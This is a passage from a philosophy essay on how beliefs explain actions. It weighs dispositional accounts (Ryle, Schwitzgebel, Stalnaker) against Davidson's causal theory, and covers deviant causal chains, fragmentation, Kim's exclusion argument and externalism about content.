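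Most of that information, though, is about what else the person would do, and it is less clear that the account tells us enough about the act itself. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum illustrate the problem with a classic finding about sorting cards. People asked to make a pile of spades and clubs are faster and make fewer mistakes than people asked to make a pile of non-diamonds and non-hearts. The piles contain the same cards, so the difference comes from what people believe their task to be. As representationalists, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that to believe something is to have an inner representation of it that plays the right role. They suggest that people in the second group have a representation of the task that contains "not", and have to translate "spade" into "non-diamond and non-heart" before they can act. A dispositionalist can say that people with one belief are disposed to sort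 quickly and people with the other to sort slowly, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum ask where these dispositions come from.

They also argue that a disposition causes nothing by itself. A fragile glass does not break until something hits it, and a disposition to behave does not lead to behaviour without a mental event, such as the activation of a representation. A dispositionalist could reply that Ana's noticing the cold is such an event, but this does not settle whether her belief is itself a cause.

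Schwitzgebel addresses the complaint about depth in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022). He says that nobody insists extraverts must have an inner switch flipped to "E" on the grounds that we would otherwise have no causal explanation of their behaviour. Inner structures certainly help to explain why people fetch beer, but he sees little evidence that these structures usually include a stored representation with the same content as the belief. Even if they always did, he would not define belief by such a representation.

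This is a good answer to the claim that beliefs must be stored representations. It does not explain why the second group sorts more slowly, and Schwitzgebel can accept that the explanation lies in people's inner workings. But the belief, as he understands it, then explains less. We learn from it which pattern the slow sorting belongs to but not why the pattern includes it.

### Beliefs without desires

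In 1957 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm raised an objection that convinced many philosophers that belief could not be a disposition to behave. In Schwitzgebel's example of the objection, Geronimo believes that his aunt will arrive at the railway terminal in twenty-five minutes. He is disposed to go there only if he wants to pick her up and has a reasonable idea of how to get there. We therefore cannot say which behaviour his belief disposes him towards without mentioning his desires and other beliefs. The idea that what a belief leads to depends on the rest of the person's mind is often called holism.

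Schwitzgebel accepts Chisholm's point. He says that mentioning other beliefs would be circular only for someone who hoped to replace all talk of belief with talk of something else, which is not his aim. He also relies on dispositions to feel and think. Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", creatures who have beliefs about the weather but cannot act on them. Schwitzgebel can count them as believers because they have the appropriate experiences and draw the appropriate conclusions.

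Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that this underestimates the problem. Most people who thought a cup contained hemlock would leave it alone, but Socrates drank from it. Someone who believes it is 6.30 a.m. may go back to sleep or leap out of bed to catch a train, and would act differently again at an airport or on a battlefield. Moore and Botterill say that these beliefs have no typical effects for a stereotype to describe. Beer in the fridge is a misleading example because people tend to want much the same things from a fridge. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena has hardly any regular connection with action, except that people who hold it are ready to say so if they are asked and want to be informative.

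They conclude that a belief, unlike a personality trait, is information, and how people use it depends on everything else about them. A person might believe for years that the rocks under their feet contain lithium and do nothing until industry needs lithium for batteries. They suggest that describing a belief by its typical effects is like describing the distance between two places by how long the journey takes with various kinds of transport.

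This objection is serious for stereotypes, but less so for Stalnaker's formula. The late sleeper and the commuter behave differently, but each does what would suit their own desires if it were 6.30. A single rule like this can cover endlessly many cases, so it need not become the endless list that Moore and Botterill think any account of a belief's dispositions relative to various desires would become. The formula does define beliefs and desires in terms of each other, which raises the question of whether a person's behaviour could settle what they believe.

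### Telling a weak belief from a strong desire

Suppose that Ana is no longer certain about her switch. She thinks it has a 0.9 chance of heating the house, and a warm house is worth 10 to her. Her neighbour Bea has the same kind of switch. She thinks it has only a 0.3 chance of working, but a warm house is worth 30 to her. If each of them multiplies the chance by the value, they get the same result:

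- For Ana, 0.9 × 10 = 9.
- For Bea, 0.3 × 30 = 9.

If they act whenever this product exceeds the cost, both will flip the switch when the cost is below 9 and neither will when it is above 9. We therefore cannot tell from their choices about the switch that Ana has more confidence in it.

A different choice can show how Ana and Bea differ. Suppose each could instead have an engineer come, at a cost of 7, and both know the engineer has a 0.5 chance of getting the heating to work. The visit is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to Ana, so she turns it down. It is worth 0.5 × 30 = 15 to Bea, so she accepts. We can now tell that Bea wants a warm house more than Ana does, so she must have less confidence in the switch.

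This works only because Ana and Bea agree about the engineer's chance of success. If Bea thought it was one in six, the visit would be worth 5 to her as well, and she would also turn it down. If Bea cared three times as much about warmth as Ana and gave each way of getting it a third of the chance Ana did, they would make the same choices about heating every time. To tell them apart, we would have to look at choices about something else. If a bet cost 5 and paid 10 when the switch worked, Ana would expect to get 9 and would take it, while Bea would expect 3 and would not.

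Ana and Bea might also differ in their feelings. If the switch failed, Ana would be surprised and Bea would not. Schwitzgebel's account includes this difference, but Stalnaker's formula leaves it out.

The example shows that a single choice fits many combinations of belief and desire, but a wider range of choices can rule out most of them. Holism is therefore a less serious objection to the claim that beliefs are dispositions than it first seems. It is more of a problem for anyone who wants to explain an action by a single disposition, as we explain a glass's breaking by its brittleness.

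### How a disposition can be true or false

All three accounts allow false beliefs to explain actions. Ryle's skater will keep to the edge even if the ice is a foot thick. Stalnaker's formula requires only that Ana's flip would have worked if her beliefs had been true.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum raise the related problem that beliefs are true or false but dispositions do not seem to be. It makes no sense to ask whether the brittleness of a glass is true. They think representationalists can easily explain how beliefs can be true or false, since a representation can represent things correctly or incorrectly.

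Dispositionalists can borrow an idea from Frank Ramsey's "Facts and Propositions" (1927), which discusses a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. Ramsey suggested that we could call a set of actions a belief that something is so if the actions are useful when it is so and not otherwise. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if they are poisonous, so the chicken's belief is that they are poisonous, and it is true if they are. J. T. Whyte developed the idea in "Success Semantics" (1990), which holds, roughly, that a belief is true in whatever circumstances would guarantee that actions based on it satisfy the desires behind them.

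On this view, Ana's belief counts as the belief that the switch controls the boiler because her flipping the switch would succeed if that were true. The view also explains why true beliefs are useful.

However, success on one occasion is not enough to make a belief true. Suppose a man thinks his train leaves at nine when it leaves at ten, and his watch is an hour slow. He reaches the platform when his watch shows nine and catches the train. His belief about the timetable is still false, and he succeeds only because his mistakes cancel out. Stalnaker avoids this problem by asking what would work if the man's other beliefs were true too. With an accurate watch, arriving when it showed nine would be the right thing to do only if the train left at nine.

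But to apply this test we have to know what else the man believes, so we cannot work out the content of one belief on its own. The belief about Napoleon is also difficult, since few actions depend on where he died. A quiz contestant might succeed by acting on it, but it would be odd if quizzes gave the belief its content.

### Which disposition was at work?

Ana's belief that the click will bring the dog down disposes her to flip the switch, just as her belief about the boiler does. Ryle says that to act from a motive is to do the sort of thing the motive inclines one to do. If we apply the same test to beliefs, Ana acts on both of hers, since either would lead her to flip the switch. But she flips it only for the heat, so the test fails the selection requirement.

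When a man leaves a well-paid post for a humbler government job, we may wonder whether he did it from patriotism or to avoid military service. To settle this, Ryle says, we should consider whether his words, actions and embarrassments, then and at other times, are those of a patriotic man or a timid one. This is sensible advice if he is only one of these, but if he is both, knowing more about his character will not tell us which motive he acted on.

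Alvarez (2015), in *Ryle on Motives and Dispositions*, discusses another familiar criticism, that someone can boast from vanity just once without being a vain person. Alvarez concludes that motives are not dispositions. To say that a man boasted from vanity is to say that he wanted admiration and thought that boasting would or might win it. Davidson had already noticed that Ryle's analysis depends on this want and belief, because Ryle's vain man does whatever he *thinks* will win admiration. Ryle's explanation by motive therefore contains an explanation by belief, so his account of motives cannot show how belief explanations work.

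Ryle has a more promising idea elsewhere. He points out that a bird that is flying south may also be migrating. When we say that it is migrating, we describe the same event but add information, including something about what the bird would do in other conditions. Perhaps "Ana is flipping the switch for the heat" is similar. While she flips it, she is ready to listen for the boiler and to try again if the radiators stay cold. This resembles Alston's test, but with a temporary readiness instead of a plan.

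This would often pick out the right belief, but Ana's case is harder because she cares about both results. If the dog did not come down, she might call it, even though the dog was not why she flipped the switch. A dispositionalist would have to say that her readiness to check the radiators plays a part in the flip and her readiness to call the dog does not. But she is ready to do both when she flips the switch, and it is not obvious what "plays a part" could mean beyond that.

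### Whether Stalnaker's formula connects an act with its purpose

Ryle gives a series of answers much like Anscombe's. A man digs in a ditch to find the larvae of an insect. He wants to learn what they live on so that he can test an ecological hypothesis, which interests him because it bears on another hypothesis about natural selection. Ryle says that the man is placing each interest under a more general one, rather as scientists place special laws under general laws. But an interest in natural selection does not include an interest in ditches. The man connects the two by believing that the larvae in this ditch could help him test the ecological hypothesis, and Ryle does not explain how that belief joins his interests.

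Schwitzgebel's stereotype for the beer belief includes a disposition to look in the fridge if one wants a beer. This also assumes the connection between wanting a beer and looking in the fridge without explaining it.

Stalnaker's formula does better because it includes desires and what would satisfy them. Flipping the switch would satisfy Ana's desire for a warm house if her beliefs were true, which links the act to its purpose. The formula also works for the man at the pump with the cut pipe, since his pumping would fill the tank if the pipe were sound, as he believes it is.

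But an agent can do something that would satisfy a desire without doing it for that purpose. Suppose that Anscombe's man who is only doing his usual job would be glad if the household died, although he pumps only for his wages. If his beliefs are true, pumping will satisfy both desires, and the formula does not distinguish between them. Nor does it exclude the daydreamer who rocks the pump handle without realising it. He wants to fill the tank, and his movement would help to fill it if his beliefs were true, but he is not moving the handle in order to fill it. To exclude him, we would have to add that the movement must come from his disposition and not merely fit it.

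The formula also has trouble with people who have not combined their beliefs to work out a means to an end. Ana might believe that the switch controls the boiler and that the boiler heats the house, but never have connected the two. If both beliefs were true, flipping the switch would be a way to heat the house. So if she sits shivering beside the switch without flipping it, the formula implies that she lacks one of the beliefs, even if she would sincerely assert both.

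Stalnaker answers that a person's beliefs can be fragmented, with different groups of beliefs guiding action in different situations. For example, the philosopher David Lewis believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He had never brought the three beliefs together. Ana's two beliefs might similarly belong to different fragments. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also accept fragmentation, but they doubt that a dispositionalist can explain it. They say that if there are no stored representations to separate, it is unclear what is fragmented, and talk of fragments only restates how the person behaves.

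Stalnaker's formula explains why the act suited that purpose, given what the agent believed, but not what makes it true that the agent acted for that purpose.

### Walking to Covent Garden

Hunter, in *The Nature of Believing*, argues that belief is not a disposition. He begins with Tamar, who walks to Covent Garden because there is an Underground station there. In walking, she uses an ability she has whatever she believes about the Underground. Someone else might walk the same way to go to the opera. Tamar's belief shows in her walking there for the reason that there is a station, not in the walking itself.

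Hunter makes the same criticism of Ryle's example of the skater. Skating warily exercises the ability to skate, and saying that the ice is thin exercises the ability to make assertions. The skater's belief shows only in his doing these things because, as he sees it, the ice is thin. Hunter thinks a person's beliefs show only in this way, whatever the person does, thinks or feels. Solubility is a disposition to dissolve, but if he is right, there is nothing that believing could be a disposition to do.

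He agrees that Tamar's belief makes her more likely to walk to Covent Garden. But arriving in London also makes her more likely to use the Underground, and it only gives her an opportunity to use abilities she already had in Toronto, not a new ability or disposition. He suggests that believing is more like being in a place, a position from which a person can act.

The argument shows that a list of movements would not be enough to define a belief, but one act can show several things about a person at once. Ryle describes a clown who trips and tumbles just as a clumsy man does. The clown is exercising a skill because he falls on purpose, after much rehearsal and where the children can see him. Similarly, Tamar's walk might show both that she can walk and what she believes. Without the belief she could still walk, but she would not tend to head for Covent Garden whenever she wanted a train.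 A dispositionalist would identify that tendency with part of her belief.

A dispositionalist can also accept Hunter's account of how beliefs are manifested. Believing that there is a station at Covent Garden would then be a disposition to act, think and feel for the reason that there is one, and acting for that reason would manifest the disposition. This protects the claim that belief is a disposition, but it makes the disposition less useful for explaining actions. We wanted to know what makes it true that Tamar walked there because of her belief about the station rather than some other belief. Citing her disposition to act for the reason that there is a station does not answer this, because it assumes that we already understand what it is to act for that reason.

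A defender might answer that ordinary dispositions also involve a "because". A glass shows its fragility when it breaks because something hit it, not when it merely happens to fall apart as it is hit. But we can understand how a blow breaks a glass without mentioning fragility. Tamar's case is different. She would walk to Covent Garden for the same apparent reason even if the station had closed the year before, so she cannot be acting on the fact that the station is there. The natural alternative is that she acts on her belief that it is. We would then be explaining how beliefs lead to action by mentioning an action that a belief led to.

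Hunter does not explain this relation in other terms either. He says that being rational is being able to act in light of how things are or might have been, and he uses this idea to say what believing is. He admits that his account begs the question if someone wants to explain rationality in terms of belief, but he doubts that anyone can. A dispositionalist who shares Schwitzgebel's modest aims could say the same. The objection is therefore more effective against dispositional explanations of action than against the claim that beliefs are dispositions.

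### Acting on what one half believes

Schwitzgebel's main argument for his account comes from cases of in-between believing, where it seems wrong to say either that a person believes something or that they don't. In one, Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. Over lunch with a friend she sincerely denies it, but when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes she is suspicious and sees through his denials. She may be quite confident in each situation, so Schwitzgebel does not think she has a middling degree of confidence, like someone unsure how an election will turn out. She matches part of the stereotype for believing that her son smokes, and Schwitzgebel says that once we have described her dispositions, there is nothing more to find out about what she really believes.

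This is a plausible description of Geraldine, but it is less clear how her belief explains what she does. It seems natural to say that she accused her son last night because she believed he had been smoking, and that she criticised her friend's parenting at lunch because she believed her own son didn't smoke. If she neither fully has nor fully lacks either belief, these explanations need some adjustment. A dispositionalist could treat them as shorthand for the dispositions she manifested each time.

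Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can take both explanations at face value. They say that Geraldine stores contradictory beliefs in different fragments and that she can access different fragments in different situations. They also treat some kinds of forgetting as a failure of access. Someone who can no longer recall an old friend's name but would recognise it on a list may still have the belief stored.

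Moore and Botterill add that in-between cases need more than one kind of explanation. They discuss Schwitzgebel's example of Ben, who reads an email saying that a bridge on his way to work is closed, and plans another route. The next morning he drives towards the bridge as usual. They suggest that an old belief about his best route may still be guiding him, or that he may be acting from habit because he is too tired to remember the email. He acts on a belief only if the first explanation is right, but he drives the same way in either case. Saying only that Ben partly matches the stereotype for believing that the bridge is closed misses this difference.

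Schwitzgebel replies to the idea that people hold contradictory beliefs with the example of a man who sincerely says that women and men are intellectually equal but is surprised when a woman makes an intelligent remark. We learn little from saying that he believes both that they are equal and that they are not, unless we also say when he behaves in each way. Once we do, Schwitzgebel says, we have given the dispositional description.

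This is fair if the second belief is only a name for the man's surprise. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that claims about stored beliefs can be tested independently. A person who has stored the belief that there are eight planets, but has to infer that there are fewer than 127, should generally take longer to agree to the second statement. They do not claim that response times alone can show whether a belief is stored, since people may also be slow to retrieve a stored belief. Schwitzgebel could accept such results too, because he does not deny that people have inner representations, only that having one is what it is to believe something.

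## Whether a belief explains an action as a cause does

Ana has two beliefs that favour flipping the switch, one about the boiler and one about the dog, but she acts only on the one about the boiler. A dispositional account has trouble explaining why. On a causal account, the reason is that only the belief about the boiler caused her to flip the switch.

Few philosophers in the early 1960s would have accepted the causal account. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many were convinced that reasons could not cause anything. They thought that even someone who says "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" is not citing the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Davidson was mainly responsible for changing this, and philosophers now often treat the causal account as obvious.

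### Davidson's argument

Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* starts from the point that to explain what someone did, we have to say what about the act appealed to him. Davidson therefore takes a reason to include a "pro attitude" towards acts of some kind and a belief that the act is of that kind. He calls the two together a "primary reason". "Pro attitude" is his broad term for wanting, valuing or feeling obliged to do something. The attitude need not be a considered one, since a man might long all his life to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing. Ana's primary reason is that she wants to heat the house and believes that flipping the switch would heat it.

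The argument then has five steps:

1. Anyone who acts for a reason has a primary reason for the act.
2. A person can have a primary reason for an act, and do the act, without doing it for that reason.
3. So when someone does act for a reason, something more must be true, which we express by saying that she acted *because* she had the reason.
4. If the reason caused the act, that would account for the "because", and nobody has a satisfactory alternative.
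5. So the primary reason for an action is its cause.

Davidson's opponents thought that a reason explains an act by placing it in a familiar pattern. One of them, A. I. Melden, discussed a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. Davidson lists facts that might make up the pattern: the driver is approaching a turn, knows that he ought to signal, knows that raising his arm is the way to do it, and raises his arm. All of this could be true of a driver who raised his arm to wave to a friend. The listed facts give the driver a reason to raise his arm, but they don't make it the reason why he raised it.

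The causal account meets the selection requirement in Ana's case, because only the belief about the boiler caused the flip. It also allows for the person who hoovers early both to save time and to annoy the neighbour, since an event can have several causes. And it explains how people can be wrong about their own reasons. Davidson imagines someone who poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. The poisoner may sincerely give the kinder motive and be mistaken about which motive caused him to act.

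A false belief can also explain an action. In a later essay, "Intending", Davidson describes a man who wants to fly to London, England, and boards a plane marked "London" because he believes it is going there. The plane is going to London, Ontario. His belief and desire explain why he boarded the plane marked "London", but they explain why he boarded a plane to Ontario only if we add where the plane was going. Similarly, Ana's belief explains why she flipped the switch, but we have to add a fact about the wiring to explain why she turned on the lamp.

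The weak point is the claim that there is no satisfactory alternative. Capraru thinks opponents have since found some, such as Carl Ginet's proposal that an intention accompanying the act picks out the reason without having to cause anything. He therefore defends the causal account instead by pointing out that people very often do what they have reason to do. We should expect this if reasons cause actions, but it looks like an enormous coincidence if they don't. Capraru suggests that we rarely ask why it happens because it is so familiar, just as children ask how cars move but seldom ask how animals do.

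This is a good argument that beliefs and desires are among the causes of what people do. It helps less with selection. Capraru himself separates the claim that reasons cause the actions done for them from the stronger claim that causing an action is what makes something the reason for it, and the first could be true without the second. A general correlation between reasons and actions doesn't show what made Ana's flip an act done for the heat.

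### States, definitions and laws

An old objection is that a belief is a state, whereas causes are events. Davidson replies that we often cite states as causes, as when we say that a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect. He accepts that a long-standing defect needs some further event to bring the bridge down. Actions usually follow such an event. The driver notices his turn coming up, and Ana, who has believed for years that the switch controls the boiler, notices this evening that she is cold. Where we can't find such an event, we are like engineers who know about the defect but not what set off the collapse.

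Another objection relies on Hume's principle that a cause and its effect are only contingently connected. Wanting a warm house seems to be connected by definition with trying to get one, so, according to the objection, it could not cause the attempt. Davidson answers that logical connections hold between descriptions of events, while causal connections hold between the events themselves. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by definition, but the fire still had a cause. Sayre-McCord (1989), in *Functional Explanations and Reasons as Causes*, accepts that reasons and actions are conceptually connected, because we define beliefs and desires partly by their function. But he argues that Hume's principle does not apply to things we define in this way. A painkiller, for example, is by definition something that relieves pain, and it still causes the relief.

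That example may bring back the worry about opium and its dormitive virtue. Davidson discusses the similar case of solubility. "It dissolved because it was soluble" tells us something, since not everything dissolves in water, but we would learn more from a description of the crystal's structure. He thinks desires explain more than solubility does because no single test defines them, and they also show in feelings and in actions they don't give reasons for. This is close to how a dispositionalist says belief explanations can be informative, so the causal account has no clear advantage on the information requirement.

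The remaining objection is that causes need laws, and there seem to be no strict laws about what people with a given belief and desire will do. Davidson points out that we can be certain a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. There may be a law that covers the case, but it need not describe the events as we did. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law linking events reported on those pages. Davidson suggests that the laws that cover Ana's flipping the switch may likewise be about neurons or chemistry and not about beliefs.

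This reply depends on the distinction between what causes an event and which description of the cause explains it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* gives the example of Jack, who wakes Jill by coming into the room. "Jack's walking into the room" and "Jack's stomping into the room" may describe the same event, which woke her however we describe it, but only the second description explains why she woke. We can ask whether describing Ana's state as the belief that the switch controls the boiler is like mentioning the stomping or like mentioning page 5.

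### Events or inner sentences

Davidson's account requires states and events that cause actions, but not a separate item in the brain for each belief. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that there were such items. On the view he defended in *Psychosemantics* (1987), Ana has something like a sentence stored in her mind, with parts that stand for the switch and the boiler. Mental processes work on the form of such sentences, much as a calculator works on patterns of voltage rather than numbers. The calculator still gets its sums right because its circuits handle the patterns in ways that suit the numbers they stand for. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's representationalism is a later version of this view.

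Fodor says more than Davidson about how a belief could join a purpose to an act. In "Freedom to Act", another later essay, Davidson notices that someone may want something, believe that a certain act is the best way to get it, and yet never put the two together. He says only that the reasoning may fail to occur. Fodor can add that the two representations never entered the same process, which would explain why Ana might sit shivering next to the switch. Because of this extra detail, Fodor's explanation is false if people have no such inner sentences, though Davidson's might still be true.

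### The climber

"Freedom to Act" also contains the best-known problem for the causal account. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows he could do this by loosening his hold. This want and belief unnerve him so much that his hold loosens. He does not choose to let go, and he does not do it intentionally.

The climber had a primary reason for loosening his hold, and it caused him to loosen it. Causation by the right belief and desire is therefore not enough for acting on them. Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, points out that Davidson's original paper stated only necessary conditions, so the climber case does not refute it. We can add that the reason must cause the act "in the right way". But Davidson had complained that his opponents could not account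 for "because", and Speaks asks whether adding "in the right way" leaves Davidson's own "because" equally unexplained.

According to Brewer, the problem is that the climber's belief and desire make his hold loosen and give him a reason to let go, but their giving him a reason plays no part in causing the hold to loosen. It seems any equally horrible thought would have had the same effect on his fingers.

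A different kind of deviance occurs outside the agent. In Daniel Bennett's example, a man shoots at someone and misses widely, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong proposed that a person brings about a result intentionally only if events roughly follow the course he reasoned they would. Here, that course was that pulling the trigger would fire a bullet that killed the victim. Davidson was not sure whether this proposal could be made to work.

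The case of the pigs matters less for belief explanation than the case of the climber. However the victim died, the man pulled the trigger because he believed that doing so would kill him, just as someone can pump to fill a tank even when the pipe is cut. In the climber's case, the step from the belief to the movement goes wrong, and Davidson thought this problem could not be solved. Keil defends Davidson's pessimism in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, but others have tried to say what the right way is for a belief to cause a movement.

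### Guidance

One proposal is that the agent must guide the movement as it happens. Harry Frankfurt developed this idea in "The Problem of Action" (1978), where he compared acting to coasting downhill in a car. The driver may be satisfied with the car's speed and direction and do nothing to change them. But he is ready to steer or brake, so the car's movement is under his guidance, whereas the climber's fingers slip without the climber's guidance.

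A causal theorist can add guidance to the account. In the version Speaks outlines, a person's attitudes must continue to guide basic acts, and larger acts must also come about according to a plan. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues instead that philosophers should stop trying to rescue causal theories and start from the idea that an agent is someone in control.

Guidance gives the right result for the climber, but whether it connects an act to its purpose depends on how we describe it. Suppose we say that Ana guides her hand in the sense that she would correct it if it missed the switch. Then she is in control of flipping the switch, but she would be equally in control if she were flipping it for the dog. If we say instead that she is guiding her movements towards warming the house by flipping the switch, we get the connection, but only because we included it in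 the description. Explaining the guidance by her plan would not help, because Alston's account of plans leaves the same connection unexplained.

### Sensitivity to what the agent believes

Another proposal is that the movement must vary with the content of the agent's beliefs and desires. Christopher Peacocke developed a version of this in *Holistic Explanation* (1979). Suppose the climber had believed that he could free himself only by pressing a catch on his harness. If he had been acting on his belief, he would have pressed the catch. But his nerves loosened his hold, and the thought of pressing the catch would probably have unnerved him just as much, so his hold would have loosened anyway. By contrast, if Ana had believed that the next switch along controlled the boiler, her hand would have gone to that one.

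This condition seems to me the most useful of the repairs, because we can state it without saying what the agent was acting for. It requires only that what an agent does depends on which act she believes would get her what she wants. This dependence is a large part of the connection requirement.

For a person to be acting, it is not quite enough that their movement varies with their intention as it should. Peacocke considers a neurophysiologist who reads off what another person intends and stimulates that person's nerves to produce the matching movement. It is doubtful that the person is acting, and Peacocke excludes causal chains that run through someone else's intentions. This rule handles the example but looks made for the purpose, and a sufficiently reliable helper might seem no more of an obstacle to action than an artificial nerve.

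### Smith's third ingredient

Michael Smith starts from the standard view among David Hume's followers, stated in *The explanatory role of being rational* (2009), that an action is a bodily movement suitably caused by a desire and by a belief that the movement has "some suitable chance" of satisfying the desire. The quoted phrase allows for Davidson's example of a man making carbon copies who isn't confident that they will come out. But in *Beyond Belief and Desire*, Smith argues that a belief and a desire cannot explain even the simplest action unless we add that the agent exercised her capacity to be instrumentally rational, which is roughly the capacity to take what she believes to be the means to what she wants.

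If Ana sits shivering beside the switch, she has the belief and the desire but is not exercising this capacity. Neither is the climber when his grip fails. Smith's addition therefore deals with both people who never put their attitudes together and people whose attitudes cause their movements in the wrong way.

*The Agent's Role in the Causation of Action* uses a case from David Velleman to object that someone can exercise this capacity without fully taking part in what she does. Mary meets an old friend to settle a small disagreement, gets provoked, and speaks more and more sharply until they part in anger. She later realises that her grievances had already hardened into a decision to end the friendship, and that this decision made her remarks sharp. Her desires led to the decision and the decision led to the remarks in the ordinary way, yet she may feel that it was her resentment speaking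 and not her.

The case raises a question about agency, but it doesn't seem to count against explaining actions by beliefs. If Mary believed, without admitting it to herself, that sharp remarks would end the friendship, that belief could help explain why she made them.

A more serious difficulty is that Smith's third ingredient, the capacity to join means to ends, is so close to what we wanted to explain. To exercise it is to be moved towards an act because one believes the act will serve one's purpose. If we explain how Ana's belief joined the flip to the heating by saying that she exercised this capacity, we say that there was a link but not what it consists in. Smith could reply that we recognise the capacity across many occasions, in someone who changes her means as her beliefs about them change. That is a fair reply, but it relies on sensitivity to content.

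### How content could be idle

Sensitivity to content helps only if content can affect what a body does. Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), gives the example of a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. Her words mean something, but the glass would still have shattered if they had meant something else or nothing. Similarly, Ana's belief might cause her hand to move only because of the belief's physical properties, and the fact that it is about the boiler might make no difference.

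Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument, which he set out in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998), gives this worry a precise form. The following claims all seem plausible, but they cannot all be true:

- Ana's belief is something distinct from any physical state of her brain, although it depends on her brain.
- Her belief causes her hand to move.
- Every physical event that has a cause has a physical cause that is enough to bring it about.
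- An event doesn't have two separate causes, each sufficient by itself, except in unusual cases such as that of a man whom two assassins shoot at the same moment.

The movement of Ana's hand has a sufficient cause in her brain and nerves. If her belief is distinct from these physical causes, it contributes nothing to causing the movement. Kim's own solution was to deny that beliefs are distinct from the physical. We can define a belief by its causal role and then discover which brain state plays that role in a given person. On any occasion, the belief then has the causal powers of that state. This would make beliefs causes, but it leaves open whether their content helps to explain what they cause.

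Davidson avoids the conflict by saying that each mental event is a physical event. Sayre-McCord explains why many philosophers find this unsatisfying. If psychological descriptions have no bearing on why the body moved, it is hard to see how having a particular reason could have caused the person's action, even if we can describe the cause in psychological terms.

The content of a belief can also depend on things outside the believer. Hilary Putnam (1975) imagined a planet just like Earth except that its rivers and taps contain a different chemical, which its inhabitants also call "water". A woman on Earth and her double on the other planet could be alike inside, though one has beliefs about water and the other about the other liquid. When thirsty, they both turn on the tap with the same movement, so the difference between their beliefs seems to make no difference to what their bodies do.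 Similarly, whether a coin is genuine or counterfeit depends on where it was made, but a vending machine will accept a good enough counterfeit.

Fodor responded in *Psychosemantics* that the doubles' thoughts also share a kind of content that depends only on what is inside them, and that it is this content that explains their actions. Others reply that we are usually explaining more than a movement of the hand, since one woman gets water and the other gets something else. But that difference comes from what is in the pipes, so it doesn't show that the difference in their beliefs had any effect.

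### Sehon's argument

Sehon (2000), in *An argument against the causal theory of action explanation*, argues that beliefs do not causally explain behaviour, because they could do so only if they were brain states, and they are not. He thinks belief explanations can still succeed because they are teleological, meaning that they give an action's purpose without citing its cause.

The argument is valid, so a causal theorist has to reject one of its premises. Which one depends largely on what it takes for a belief to be a brain state. A functionalist will probably deny that the belief that a switch controls a boiler is any one kind of brain state, because creatures with very different brains could have it. But the functionalist can say that in Ana some brain state plays the role of this belief. If that is enough for the belief to be a brain state, Sehon's second premise looks too strong. If it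 isn't enough, we need a reason to accept his first premise, that the belief can explain causally only if it is a brain state.

Lynne Rudder Baker rejects this first premise. In *How beliefs explain* (1995), she argues that even if beliefs were brain states, they would not causally explain anything by virtue of being brain states. She objects to philosophers who begin with a theory of what a cause must be and then find that most of the explanations people rely on don't qualify. People look for the causes of child abuse or of a growing budget deficit, and will pay millions to find them. These explanations don't depend on identifying a deficit with a physical state.

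### Which of a billion beliefs?

Schwitzgebel raises a difficulty about content for accounts like Fodor's. Cynthia gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. She believes that there is beer in the fridge, that there is beer in the door of the fridge, that there are at least three bottles of Lucky Lager in it, and that there is some cheap beer in the usual place. If such contents can vary in nine independent ways, with ten possibilities for each, there are a billion of them, and Cynthia might readily agree to any one. If an inner representation caused her to get up, there should be a fact about exactly which of the billion it was, or which group of them.

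Schwitzgebel thinks it would be absurd to look for a fact about which of two similar beliefs caused an action. Suppose someone explains that Cynthia went to the kitchen because she believed there was beer in the fridge. We would not use a brain scanner to correct them and say that she really went because she believed there was Lucky Lager in the door.

A representationalist could say that Cynthia has a single detailed representation, something like a labelled map of the kitchen, and that our sentences describe parts of it. Schwitzgebel replies that a map implies more than Cynthia believes. If it contains a triangle, it implies that the angles add up to 180 degrees, but Cynthia may know no geometry and not believe this. We would also have to say which parts of the map she was using when she stood up, which raises the original question again.

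The difficulty is less pressing for a causal theorist who follows Davidson and does not assume that every belief is a separate item in the mind. To meet the selection requirement, the theorist must explain what makes it true that Ana acted on her belief about the boiler and not on her belief about the dog. The theorist need not choose between "this switch controls the boiler" and "the switch by the door controls the boiler", which are two ways of describing much the same state. Still, the theorist should be able to explain why some descriptions of the cause are better than others.

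### Wiring, programming and counterfactuals

Dretske tries to show how content could matter by distinguishing two kinds of cause. When a visitor presses a button and a bell rings, the pressing is the triggering cause. The work of the electrician who wired the button is a structuring cause, because it explains why pressing the button rings the bell rather than, for example, opening the garage. Dretske thinks that content is also a structuring cause. Ramsey's chicken, for example, has a brain state that occurs when a certain kind of caterpillar is nearby. After a few unpleasant meals, the chicken's brain connects this state with keeping away because the state indicates those caterpillars. What the state indicates therefore helps to explain why it now causes the chicken to keep away.

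Dretske's account works well for habits that an animal learns by trial and error, but Ana's belief is harder to explain this way. Dretske allows for error by saying that a state can acquire the job of indicating something and then fail to do it, but Ana's switch has never controlled the boiler. If her brother told her this morning that it did, she has had no chance to learn from results. Dretske would then have to explain her new belief by the history of its parts, such as her ideas of switches and boilers, and it isn't clear how that history gives the whole belief its effect on her hand.

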